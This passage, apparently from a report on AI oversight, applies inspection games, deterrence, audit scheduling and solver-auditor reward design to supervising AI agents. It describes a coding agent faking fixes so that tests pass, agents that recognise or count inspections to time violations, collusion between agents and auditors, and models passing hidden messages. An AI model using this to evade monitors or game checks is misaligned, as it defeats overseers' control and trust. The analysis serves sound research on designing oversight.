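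Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors may reveal a broken shelf bracket, which the human operator can't see. If the bracket is broken, the stack topples 70% of the time (worth −1,000), an item drops 20% of the time (−700), and nothing bad happens straight away in the remaining 10% (0). The expected payoff is

$$0.7 \times (-1000) + 0.2 \times (-700) = -840.$$

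If the shelf is sound, similar arithmetic gives +430. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the grab at

$$0.7 \times 430 + 0.3 \times (-840) = +49.$$

A request costs 100 and overseeing is free. If the operator oversees, she either allows the grab or stops it.

Suppose the robot detects a broken bracket, but the operator would treat a request as routine. Her estimate would stay at +49, so she would let the grab go ahead. The robot expects this and grabs the item without asking, because a question would cost 100 and change nothing. The expected loss is 840, although the robot knew about the danger and the operator would have stopped the grab if she had known too.

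If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab. The robot must still consider that she might want the grab anyway, so asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would object to a hazardous grab is above $100/840 \approx 12\%$. Tong sets that chance at 50%, so this shared understanding is worth an average of $0.3 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$ per proposal.

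The operator's initial estimate of the danger doesn't affect that 12% threshold. It matters only when requests carry no warning, because she then intervenes only if that estimate is above 34%. Tong's avoidable harm occurs when the operator's estimate is below 34% but asking would have been worthwhile if she had believed the request.

A request can remain useful even if the robot sometimes asks about sound shelves. If 30% of cases are hazardous, a request still raises the operator's estimate of the probability of a hazard above 34% unless the robot also asks about more than 84% of sound shelves. If only 1% are hazardous, that limit falls to 2%. Agents that work on mostly safe tasks must therefore request review very sparingly if people are to act on their requests. The earlier calculation, in which a coding agent asked for review only of its shaky changes, assumed that the monitor would respond.

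**Learning to believe the agent.** The operator can also learn from experience. In the warehouse, one hazardous grab is enough to take her estimate past the 34% threshold. Even the mildest outcome is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one, so seeing it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%. But learning this way costs her 840 on average. Subtler faults take much longer to recognise. If a hazard raised the rate of visible problems only from 1% to 2%, Tong's formula implies that she would need between 45 and 220 rounds, on average, to pass the same threshold.

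Alternatively, the robot can keep asking whenever it detects a hazard, even though the operator ignores the first request. In Tong's model, the operator understands what the request means by the next round and intervenes from then on. This is better than never asking if the chance that she would object is above $12\%/\gamma$. The threshold is slightly higher than before because the benefit arrives a round late. Tong doesn't work out the best mix of asking and learning from outcomes, and a later section explains why games with private information are hard to solve.

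### Conditions behind the guarantees

Overman and Bayati gave the human no way to override an agent that doesn't ask for review, to represent situations in which stepping in by force is too slow or too expensive. Tong's game has the same rule. Relying on the agent to ask works poorly when its aims conflict with the company's. The next section covers such agents.

A company can make some requests compulsory instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action, and tells developers to build mechanisms that make agents pause for human input. It would relax these requirements only for agents that have proved reliable. OpenAI, for example, requires its coding agent to get approval for anything outside its sandbox. Compulsory requests work for risks that someone can describe in advance, such as deleting a database.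 They wouldn't catch the broken bracket, which only the robot knew about, unless every fast grab needed approval.

The minimum-oversight theorem also assumes that at least one pair of policies is perfectly safe. The running example has no such pair if every change must get a verdict from a monitor that misses one fault in five. Even if the agent asks for review of every change and the monitor always checks, 2% of all changes are faulty and get through. The theorem then wouldn't apply, though the company could still compare the costs of different policies.

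Real reviewers miss faults even after looking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Even if an agent asked for review at the right moment, such a reviewer would help little unless the agent also told her what to look for.

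When a company runs several agents, they may not defer as a group even if each would defer on its own. Agrawal and colleagues prove that they do defer as a group if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values. For an example where the group doesn't defer, take an agent with $\sigma = 21$ and a human with $\beta = 20$, so that the agent asks about any change with an expected value between −11 and 11. It asks about a change with an expected value of 3. If another agent's work raises that expected value to 30 and leaves the uncertainty the same, the first agent goes ahead without asking.

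The shared reward is the most important assumption. An agent whose goals were to avoid unsafe actions and save the human time would already be mostly safe. The Oversight Game requires only the control layer to have these goals, and the system that proposes actions can have others. A small, separate control layer may be easier to train and test than the whole system. But designers choose the reward used in training, and the trained policy may pursue a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. The separation is also weaker if one model both proposes actions and decides whether to ask about them.

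*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent five separate objectives in strict order, a design that relies less on the agent's uncertainty or on a single combined reward. Deference to humans ranks above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The paper proves that the chance of a safety violation stays bounded even when the agent learns each objective imperfectly. Designers would still have to make sure the agent has learned the right ranking, and an agent that always puts deference first would need another rule for deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

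## When the agent reacts to the chance of being inspected

An agent whose aims conflict with the company's has no reason to ask for review of the changes it would like to hide, so the company has to choose which changes to inspect. The agent may adjust its behaviour to the chance of an inspection. Suppose the coding agent can fake a fix by making the tests pass without removing the bug. Each faked fix is a *violation* that gains the agent $g = 2$, because faking takes less work and usually earns the same approval. If the company catches the violation, the agent loses $P = 10$. For now, assume that only violations cause faults and that the monitor raises no false alarms.

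### Deterrence at a fixed inspection rate

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it, after allowing for the chance and size of the punishment, than from spending their time on something else. If the company inspects a share $x$ of changes and an inspection detects a violation with probability $d$, then a violation is worth

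$$g - xdP$$

to the agent. With $d = 0.8$ this is $2 - 8x$, so the agent complies if the company inspects more than 25% of changes.

Only the product of $x$ and $P$ matters here, so the company can inspect less if the penalty is larger. With $P = 100$ it would need to inspect 2.5% of changes, and with $P = 1{,}000$ only 0.25%. Becker similarly concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by rarely catching anyone but punishing very severely. He doubted that real offenders are indifferent to risk, because the evidence he had suggested that they respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his theory, this means that they like taking risks, and a moderate probability and severity are then usually best.

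False alarms also weaken deterrence, because complying is less attractive if a compliant agent still risks the penalty. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) observed this effect in laboratory experiments. With a false-alarm rate of $f = 0.05$, the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 25% to $g/((d-f)P) \approx 27\%$.

### The inspection game

Becker's calculation takes the inspection rate as given, but a company that finds no violations will be tempted to inspect less. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied this kind of interaction during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were considering how to verify arms control agreements. His *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) works out how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban.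 *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents the field that grew from such problems as an extension of statistical testing, in which somebody who knows about the inspections decides whether there will be a violation to find.

In the simplest *inspection game*, the company decides whether to inspect a change and the agent decides whether to violate, each without knowing the other's choice. An inspection costs the company $c = 4$, and an undetected violation costs it $L = 60$. Each cell gives the company's payoff and then the agent's, both measured relative to the outcome where the agent complies and the company doesn't inspect.

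| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Company inspects** | −4, 0 | −16, −6 |
| **Company doesn't inspect** | 0, 0 | −60, 2 |

The −16 is the cost of the inspection plus the expected loss from a 20% chance of missing the violation, and the −6 is the gain of 2 minus an expected penalty of 8.

No cell is stable. If the company inspects, the agent complies. If the agent complies, the company stops inspecting, the agent starts violating, and the company goes back to inspecting. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player's probability makes the other indifferent between its two options. Let $y$ be the probability of a violation. The agent is indifferent when $g = xdP$, and the company is indifferent when the expected saving from an inspection, $ydL$, equals its cost. Therefore

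$$x = \frac{g}{dP} = \frac{2}{0.8 \times 10} = 25\%, \qquad y = \frac{c}{dL} = \frac{4}{0.8 \times 60} \approx 8.3\%.$$

This equilibrium requires $g < dP$, so that certain inspection would deter the agent, and $c < dL$, so that inspecting a known violation is worthwhile. The company loses an average of $0.083 \times 60 = 5$ per change if it doesn't inspect, and the same if it does.

The company cares about both honest mistakes and deliberate violations, so it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the two together make up 8.3% of changes. If the agent makes honest mistakes in 10% of changes, as in the running example, an inspection saves 4.8 on average even without violations, more than the inspection costs. The company therefore inspects every change, which deters the agent from cheating. If a better agent makes honest mistakes in only 1% of changes, the company inspects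 less, and deliberate violations rise to about 7% of changes. The company's average loss falls only slightly, from 5.2 to 5.0.

### The paradox of penalties

The agent's violation rate, $c/(dL)$, does not depend on $g$ or $P$. If the company doubles the penalty to 20, the inspection rate halves to 12.5%, but the violation rate stays at 8.3%. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) proved this result, sometimes called the *paradox of penalties*, for a game between police and drivers.

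This happens because the police respond too. When fines rise, drivers speed less. The police then find fewer offenders and patrol less, so speeding becomes attractive again. This continues until patrols are rare enough to cancel out the higher fine. Rewarding good behaviour has the same result as punishing bad behaviour, because it also leads the police to patrol less.

Tsebelis accuses Becker and others of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is to treat a thinking opponent as part of nature. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed, unlike the chance of rain, which is the same however many people go out without an umbrella. A company makes the same mistake if it measures its agent's violation rate once and treats it as fixed.

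To reduce violations in this game, the company has to change its own incentives. If it halves the cost of an inspection to 2, violations fall to 4.2% and the inspection rate stays at 25%. Improving detection from $d = 0.8$ to $d = 0.96$ reduces violations to 6.9% and the inspection rate to 20.8%.

In a later defence, Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same result in two richer models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more strategies, and compared them with rival models that reach different conclusions. There are several ways to escape the paradox:

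- *Slow adjustment.* Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may reduce violations in the short run. If a company sets its inspection budget once a year, the short run could last a year.
- *Limited capacity.* If reviewers can inspect at most 20% of changes, a penalty of 10 doesn't deter the agent, which violates every time. Doubling the penalty brings the required rate within the reviewers' capacity, and violations drop from 100% to 8.3%.
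- *Rising costs.* Suppose each extra inspection costs more than the last because reviewers are busy, and the marginal cost is $16x$. It is then 4 at an inspection rate of 25%, as before. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate, which halves the marginal cost to 2, and violations fall to 4.2%.

Some evidence also counts against the strict result. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that found fewer offences where punishments were more severe, although comparisons between states can't establish that the punishments were the cause. A later section covers laboratory tests of the game.

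### Announcing the inspection rate

The company does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate and the agent believes it.

| Announced and actual inspection rate | Agent's response | Company's expected loss per change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Violates | 60 |
| 24% | Violates | 49.4 |
| 26% | Complies | 1.04 |
| 40% | Complies | 1.6 |
| 100% | Complies | 4 |

Announcing an inspection rate just above 25% cuts the company's loss from 5 to about 1. The remaining loss is entirely the cost of inspections. The company inspects about as often as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the agent now complies every time instead of 92% of the time. The agent is hardly worse off, since its expected payoff was already 0.

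The game theorist Michael Maschler discovered this advantage in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) calls it "inspector leadership" and gives a general proof for two-by-two games. At exactly 25% the agent is indifferent, and the theory assumes that it complies, because otherwise the inspector could announce a slightly higher rate. In practice a company should leave a wider margin, because each extra percentage point of inspection costs only 0.04 per change, whereas falling just short of the threshold costs about 48. If the company thinks that $g$ could be as high as 3, it should announce 38%, which costs about 1.5.

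Commitment also removes most of the paradox of penalties:

| | $P = 10$ | $P = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without commitment | 5 | 5 |
| Loss with commitment | about 1 | about 0.5 |

A higher penalty now saves money, as Becker's theory predicts, because the company can inspect less without losing compliance. So whether penalties help depends largely on whether the inspector can keep a promise.

A company with a well-behaved agent will still be tempted to stop inspecting, so von Stengel's inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probability others can verify. A company could have software randomly choose which changes to inspect and keep a public record of the inspections. Honest mistakes also reduce the temptation to stop, since they give the inspectors something to find.

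### When deterrence fails

No inspection rate deters the agent if $g$ exceeds $dP$. With a penalty of 2, for example, the average penalty for a violation is only 1.6 even when inspection is certain. The company should then inspect every change and accept a loss of 16 per change, or replace the agent. An upgrade could cause this problem by making violations harder to detect. With $P = 10$, deterrence becomes impossible when $d$ falls below 20%. The penalty may also be smaller than it looks, because an agent that expects to be replaced soon has little to lose.

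Deterrence also fails if the agent doesn't believe the announcement, because the agent responds to the inspection rate it expects. If it expects 10% when the actual rate is 26%, it violates every time and the company loses 48.6 per change. The agent has to learn the rate from what its developers tell it or from experience in training.

A third failure occurs if the agent can tell when the company is inspecting. If it always can, it complies during inspections and violates the rest of the time, and only inspecting everything deters it. Now suppose it recognises a share $r$ of inspections in advance. When it sees no sign of an inspection, one is less likely than the announced rate suggests. If $x_0$ is the rate that would deter an agent with no such ability, the company now needs

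$$x = \frac{x_0}{1 - (1-x_0)\,r}.$$

With $x_0 = 25\%$, the required rate is 40% if the agent recognises half of the inspections and 77% if it recognises nine in ten.

This is a realistic concern for AI. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, cite research on models that behave differently under evaluation than in real use. In code review, the company can take the simple precaution of waiting until the agent has submitted its changes before choosing which ones to inspect. The agent then can't predict an inspection, unless the kind of task reveals it. The precaution doesn't work for artificial tests, which an agent may recognise while it is still deciding what to do.

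### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

A company may run thousands of agents under one inspection policy. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal that commits to a policy for auditing people who might misreport information, such as welfare applicants. The paper assumes that when a policy allows several equilibria, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the principal.

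In one of their examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for a false claim to the higher payment is 4. If the principal audits a share $x$ of the higher claims, a false claim is worth $2 - 4x$ and an honest one is worth 1, so the threshold is again 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the principal gains almost 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 25%, applicants who qualify for the lower payment are indifferent between lying and honesty. In the worst equilibrium they all lie, and the principal gains only 0.25. No audit rate is best, because any rate above the threshold could be improved by lowering it slightly. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close to the best result as the principal wants, even when there are many possible claims.

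Their pessimism seems sensible for AI agents, because a thousand copies of one model could all start violating at the same inspection rate. Among people, whose temptations differ slightly, violations would rise gradually as the inspection rate fell.

Das and colleagues also prove that higher penalties never hurt the principal. If the penalty doubles, the principal can audit half as often. Every agent then faces the same expected penalty, so the equilibria don't change, and the principal spends less on audits. In the example, doubling the penalty to 8 raises the principal's gain from almost 1.875 to almost 1.94. The proof requires that the principal commit to its audit policy and that an audit never lead to a penalty for an honest applicant.

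The agents in this model affect one another only through which equilibrium they settle on. In *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015), the inspector spends more on inspection when the overall level of crime rises, so each agent's chance of detection depends on what the others do. An agent might then hold back because others' cheating has increased inspection, or cheat because others' good behaviour has reduced it.

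### Several rounds with a limited number of inspections

If the company has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of changes, the agent can count them and wait until they run out. Von Stengel analyses this as a *recursive game*, in which each round is a two-by-two game whose payoffs include the value of the remaining rounds.

Take a series of two changes, one inspection and a monitor that never misses a violation. As before, an uncaught violation gains the agent 2, and a caught one costs it 8 after subtracting the gain. In von Stengel's model, catching a violation also ends the game. If the company inspects the first change, the agent can safely violate on the second. If the company saves its inspection, the agent has to comply on the second. The company should inspect the first change with probability 1/6. A violation on the first change is then worth

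$$\tfrac56 \times 2 - \tfrac16 \times 8 = \tfrac13,$$

and so is waiting, because there is a 1/6 chance that the second change will be unprotected and worth 2.

For longer series, von Stengel gives explicit formulas. The table applies them to ten changes and an agent that wants to violate once. The company commits to its random schedule, so the agent complies until the inspections run out and then violates if any changes remain.

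| Inspections available for ten changes | Inspection probability for the first change | Chance that the violation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 64% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 19% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 1% |

With perfect detection, an inspection rate of just over 20% deters a violation on a single change. Two inspections for ten changes give about the same average rate, but the violation succeeds 36% of the time because the agent can see when both inspections have been used. If the company instead inspects each change independently with a probability just above 20%, the agent never knows that a change is safe from inspection, so it always complies. The average number of inspections is still about two, but the company needs spare capacity because about one series of ten changes in thirty will require more than four. Von Stengel mentions an overall inspection frequency with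 a public random device as a possible extension of the model. Keeping past inspections secret would also stop the agent from counting them.

The best inspection probability depends only on how many changes and inspections remain, so the company doesn't have to know whether the agent has already got away with a violation. This holds even if successive violations are worth different amounts, as when a thief steals nuclear material in stages and the last theft completes a bomb. However, von Stengel proves that this result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the gain from it.

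### Inspections that follow suspicion

An inspector can also use an agent's record to decide how often to inspect. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) examines services in which a provider is paid to run a large AI model but might secretly run a cheaper one. The provider puts up a deposit $S$. Auditors rerun a random share $x$ of its queries and take a fraction $\alpha$ of the deposit if they catch it cheating. Such a service is usually considered secure if the expected penalty for one query, $x\alpha S$, is at least the saving $g$ from using the cheaper model.

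Shang and colleagues show that this test is too weak when the provider answers many queries. Each penalty shrinks the deposit, so the next penalty is smaller, while the saving from cheating stays the same. Let $\delta$ be the weight the provider gives to the next round relative to this one, which mostly reflects the chance that it will still be in business. A deposit large enough to make permanent cheating unprofitable must satisfy

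$$x\alpha S \ge g\left(1 + \frac{\delta x\alpha}{1-\delta}\right).$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, the deposit needs to be 4% larger than the one-round test implies when audits are at 1% and the fraction is 20%, and almost three times as large when audits are at 20% and the fraction is 50%. By the paper's estimates, three existing services pass the one-round test, but a provider that always cheated would earn 1.5–8% more than an honest one.

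Taking the whole deposit after the first offence would solve the problem, since a cheater would lose all its future business. But audits of AI output sometimes raise false alarms, for example because two computers round numbers differently, and an honest provider would then lose everything. The paper proposes three milder changes: heavier penalties for providers with bad records, a delay before a departing provider gets its deposit back, and an audit rate that depends on past suspicion. The suspicion score is a running average of warning signs, such as unusual response times or answers that differ from other providers'. The audit rate is then

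$$\text{baseline rate} + \beta \times \text{suspicion score},$$

up to a maximum of 100%.

An honest provider's score falls towards zero, so it faces audits only at the baseline rate. In one calculation with $\delta = 0.95$, the baseline rate needed for deterrence was 37.0% if audits did not depend on suspicion ($\beta = 0$), 25.7% with $\beta = 0.25$, 14.5% with $\beta = 0.5$ and almost zero with $\beta = 1$.

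These rates probably deter less cheating than the theory predicts. The theory covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate. In simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, the best cheating strategies earned 6–9% more than honesty, although the theory predicted that cheating would be unprofitable. They earned up to about 14% more under simpler schemes with constant audit rates. Cheating became unprofitable only when the simulation used stronger initial penalties.

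The scheme also depends on cheating leaving traces. In the paper's tests on open models, the warning signs grew stronger in all nine pairs of models as a larger share of answers came from the cheaper model. If a substitute left no such signs, the auditors would audit only at the baseline rate. A coding agent that knows what reviewers find suspicious may be able to avoid doing it, so a company shouldn't let the baseline rate fall close to zero.

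### Spreading inspectors over targets

The models so far treat every violation as equally tempting, but a backdoor in the payment system is probably worth more to a hostile agent than an error in the documentation. A *Stackelberg security game* can model these differences. A defender with limited resources commits to protecting each target with some probability, and an attacker observes these probabilities and chooses one target. Kim and colleagues note that the US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used such models to plan patrols.

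Suppose the company's code has three areas with equal numbers of changes, and its reviewers can inspect 30% of all changes. The agent may attack one area. It gains 6, 2 or 1 depending on the area, and the penalty and detection probability are the same as before.

| Area | Agent's gain | Rate needed to deter | Equal inspection | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system | 6 | 75% | 30% | 67.5% |
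| User accounts | 2 | 25% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Documentation | 1 | 12.5% | 30% | 5% |

Deterring attacks in all three areas would take an average inspection rate of 37.5%, which is more than the company can manage. If the company inspects the areas equally, the agent attacks the payment system and expects to gain 3.6. The best allocation gives the agent the same expected gain, 0.6, in every area. The company can then inspect documentation very slightly less, so that the agent attacks there, where an attack does the least harm.

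Kim and colleagues propose three uses for these games in AI safety. Auditors could use them to decide which human feedback to recheck before a model is trained on it, since corrupting 1–5% of such feedback can change a model's behaviour. Evaluators could use them to divide their time among fields such as medicine, law and coding. Companies could use them to decide which models to trust with which tasks. The paper reports no experiments on any of these uses.

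The allocation above is hard to apply in practice because it requires the agent's gain from each target, and nobody has a reliable way to measure what a misaligned agent wants. Attackers may also learn only part of the inspection policy. Kim and colleagues consider full knowledge a cautious assumption because, they argue, a policy that works against a fully informed attacker will probably work against a less informed one.

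They also suggest letting the attacker stand for ordinary uncertainty about where failures will occur. That is cautious too, but it can waste inspections because it treats chance as an opponent, which is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy in reverse. Accidental bugs don't move to wherever the company inspects least. If most faults in the payment system are accidental, the company should inspect the changes where a review saves the most, and use the security game only for faults that an agent might plant.

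## Setting rewards for agents and auditors

The inspection game treats the agent's temptation $g$ and penalty $P$ as fixed, but a company can often set them. How it does so depends on what a reward is for the agent. During training, a reward is a score that makes the behaviour that preceded it more or less likely, whether or not the agent knows about the score. If another company runs the agent, the reward is money paid to the people who decide which model to run and how much computing power to use. A reward can also be continued use, since a company can stop using an agent that does badly.

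Auditors need rewards too. A company that inspects changes itself has a reason to look carefully, because it loses money on the faults it misses. An AI auditor has no such losses, so if its training penalises false alarms but not missed faults, it will learn to approve everything. Becker and the economist George Stigler raised a similar problem about law enforcement in 1974 and proposed paying enforcers enough that colluding with offenders would not be worthwhile.

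### A game between a solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan, applies the inspection game to two AI models that learn at the same time. The *solver* answers a question or abstains, and the *auditor* flags the answer as wrong or lets it pass. The principal assigns a value to each outcome:

| Solver | Auditor | Value to the principal |
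|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Doesn't flag | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer | Flags | 0.5 |
| Abstains | – | 0.1 |
| Correct answer | Flags | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer | Doesn't flag | −1.0 |

With these values, if the auditor catches a share $d$ of wrong answers, a wrong answer is worth $0.5d - (1-d)$ to the principal on average. When $d$ is above 73%, this is more than the 0.1 that abstaining is worth, so the principal would prefer a wrong answer to no answer, although the paper describes abstaining as better.

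The two models don't receive these values as rewards. The principal gives each model its own rewards and looks for the combination that leads to the most valuable behaviour. In the simplest version, the solver gains $g$ from a violation and loses $P$ if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns $R$ for exposing a violation, loses $F$ for auditing an honest answer, and pays $c$ for every audit. If audits always reveal the truth, the equilibrium audit rate $x$ and violation rate $y$ are

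$$x = \frac{g}{P}, \qquad y = \frac{c+F}{R+F}.$$

The paradox of penalties still holds, because $P$ doesn't affect $y$. But violations now depend on the auditor's rewards instead of the company's losses, so the company can reduce violations by paying the auditor more for a catch than it is worth to the company.

For the coding agent with $g = 2$, $P = 10$, $c = 4$ and $L = 60$, and with perfect detection, a company that inspects for itself and can't commit to an inspection rate faces violations in 6.7% of changes and loses 4 per change. If it instead pays an auditor 400 per catch, with no penalty for auditing honest work, violations fall to 1%. The company then pays the auditor 0.8 per change on average and loses 0.48 to undetected violations, a total of 1.28. A company that could commit to an inspection rate would lose about 0.8, so hiring a well-paid auditor is a partial substitute for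 commitment.

A penalty $F$ for auditing honest work weakens this effect. With $R = 60$, raising $F$ from 0 to 10 increases the violation rate from 6.7% to 20%.

### Why fixed rewards don't settle

The principal would prefer an honest solver and no audits, but that isn't an equilibrium if the solver has any temptation to cheat. The only equilibrium is mixed, and models that learn by small adjustments may not reach it. They can keep cycling, as in the inspection game, with violations rising when audits become rare and falling when audits become common.

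As in the inspection game, honest mistakes can make auditing everything stable, though expensive. In the running example, reviews flag 12.5% of changes even when the agent does its best. If the auditor earns $R$ for every flag that a review confirms and loses nothing otherwise, the auditor gains by auditing every change when $0.125R > 4$, or $R > 32$.

The paper's alternative is to keep changing the rewards. A *bandit algorithm*, which chooses among options of unknown value by trying them, picks one of eight reward profiles. Both models train under that profile for a while. The algorithm then measures the principal's value on separate tasks, updates its estimate for the profile and chooses again. It draws a random score for each profile from a bell curve centered on the profile's estimated value, and picks the profile with the highest score. The curve is wider for profiles it has seldom used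 recently, so it still tries them sometimes. It gives older results less weight because a profile's value changes as the models learn.

### The coding experiments

The paper tested this method with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. Training lasted 80 rounds, each with 75 training steps per model. A "hallucination" here is a wrong program, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong programs among all attempts and abstentions.

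There were three baselines. One trained only the solver, for 150 steps per round. The other two trained both models under rewards that never changed. In every case the solver earned 1 for a correct program, but the other rewards differed:

| Training | Wrong, not caught | Wrong, caught | Abstains | Final hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 0 | – | 0 | 62.2% |
| Both, fixed binary rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
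| Both, fixed default rewards | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Both, rewards chosen by bandit | −0.55 to 0.35 | −1.8 to −0.4 | 0.1 to 0.55 | 28.6% |

The rate before training was 61.9%, so only the bandit made much difference. Its final rate was 52% lower than the best baseline's. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the model trained with the bandit hallucinated on 56.75% of 400 tasks, 32% fewer than the 84% with fixed binary rewards.

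These reductions came largely from abstaining, and the solver was fairly good at choosing when to abstain. When forced to attempt the held-out tasks it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, however, it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with fixed binary rewards, and the principal's value was lower than with the untrained model. One reason may be that the principal values a caught error more than an abstention, so a solver that guesses can score higher than a cautious one when the auditor is alert.

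It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the bandit algorithm. In all three baselines, the solver got the same reward for an uncaught wrong guess as for abstaining, so guessing carried no penalty unless the auditor caught an error. Four of the bandit's eight profiles rewarded abstaining more than an uncaught wrong guess, and only one did the opposite. The bandit also used each profile about equally often (8 to 11 times), and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Switching profiles at random might have worked about as well, but none of the baselines did that. Each result also comes from a single training run.

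Rewarding the solver for abstaining doesn't work reliably either. In a variant of solver-only training that gave a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, the solver learned to abstain on 97.5% of held-out tasks and on every LiveCodeBench task. The main solver-only baseline, which gave no reward for abstaining, didn't lead the solver to abstain on nearly every task.

The collapse was not the best response to the reward. A reward-maximising solver would abstain only when its chance of success was below 10%. The bandit-trained solver got 42% of held-out tasks right when forced to attempt them all, so a solver of similar ability could have earned almost four times as much reward by always trying. We therefore can't predict what training will produce just by calculating the best response to a reward.

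### Rewards that produce too many flags or too few

An auditor that earns $R$ for a correct flag and loses $F$ for a false alarm does best to flag a change when its chance of being faulty is above

$$\frac{F}{R+F}.$$

In the running example, the company wants the auditor to flag any change with more than about a 14% chance of a fault. An auditor with equal rewards and penalties would flag only above 50%, so it would approve a change that is 40% likely to be faulty. Making the reward six times as large as the penalty lowers the threshold to about 14%. With no penalty, the auditor would do best to flag everything.

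The same calculation shows how the bandit's reward profiles give the auditor different incentives. It assumes the auditor can always write a test that exposes a real bug.

| Reward profile | Correct flag | False alarm | Silent about a bug | Silent about a correct program | Flag if chance of a bug is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-seeking | 1.7 | −0.55 | −0.2 | 0 | 22% |
| Penalty for silent failures | 1 | −1 | −0.35 | 0 | 43% |
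| Default | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Averse to false alarms | 0.75 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 71% |

When the default rewards stayed fixed, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time by the middle of training, even though the default profile looks sensible given that the right threshold by the principal's own values is 46%. The paper attributes this to the solver improving and leaving the auditor too little to find, but the solver was still wrong about 60% of the time on held-out tasks. The penalties for failed tests probably mattered as well. An invalid test reduced the auditor's reward by 2 and a test that missed the bug reduced it by 0.15, while abstaining was never penalized.

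A company can penalise an auditor for failing to flag a fault only if it discovers the fault. The paper proposes that a judge, such as a person, review every flagged answer and a random share of the others. The random choice happens after the auditor has given its verdict, and neither model sees it. In the running example, the monitor accepts 875 of every thousand changes, 20 of them faulty. Reviewing 5% of the accepted changes would take about 44 extra reviews and reveal one missed fault on average. Because the company would discover only about 5% of the auditor's misses, the penalty for each discovered miss would have to be 20 times as large as if the company reviewed everything. The coding experiments didn't need this protocol because tests showed which programs were correct.

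### Collusion

An agent and an auditor can sometimes both gain by colluding against the company. Suppose the agent loses 10 when the auditor flags it, and the auditor earns 5 for the flag. Both are better off if the agent gives the auditor something worth between 5 and 10 to keep quiet. No such deal is possible if the auditor earns at least as much from a flag as the agent loses, so preventing these deals under a larger penalty for the agent requires a larger reward for the auditor.

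Random reviews make collusion harder. If the company secretly reviews 10% of unflagged changes, the auditor's silence saves the agent only 9 on average. By staying silent, the auditor gives up its reward of 5 and risks a penalty $K$ for the miss. No deal benefits both if $5 + 0.1K > 9$, so the penalty must be above 40.

AI models can end up in the same position without money or an explicit agreement. Under the fixed default rewards, the solver earned 0.1 for a wrong answer that nobody caught, and the auditor lost nothing by staying silent, so neither had much reason to change. The principal lost 1 each time this happened. Models might also collude on purpose, and the paper cites research in which language models pass hidden messages to each other in ordinary text.

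One test gives weak evidence that the bandit-trained solver and auditor did not collude. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, the average value was 0.165, compared with 0.173 for pairs from the same stage. However, all the auditors came from one training run, and the paper doesn't treat the test as evidence of robustness to collusion. A judge from outside the training process is a more direct safeguard.

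### Paying for results that are costly to verify

When another company runs the agent, the customer needs a contract with that company but may not know how good its work is. The classic treatment of this problem is *costly state verification*. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studied agreements in which one party's income is private unless somebody pays to verify it.

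Suppose a lender finances a project that will earn between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and only the borrower sees the earnings. The payment must be the same for every report the lender doesn't verify, because otherwise the borrower would always choose the one with the lowest payment. This helps explain why simple debt is so common. If the borrower owes 40, the lender verifies only when the borrower reports earning less than that, which happens 40% of the time.

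A company could use the same principle to buy code changes. It would pay a flat price per change and verify only when the operator asks for more, for example because a change took an unusual amount of computing. As in the inspection game, the company must commit to verifying, because it has little reason to keep doing so when operators are honest.

### Adaptive contracts

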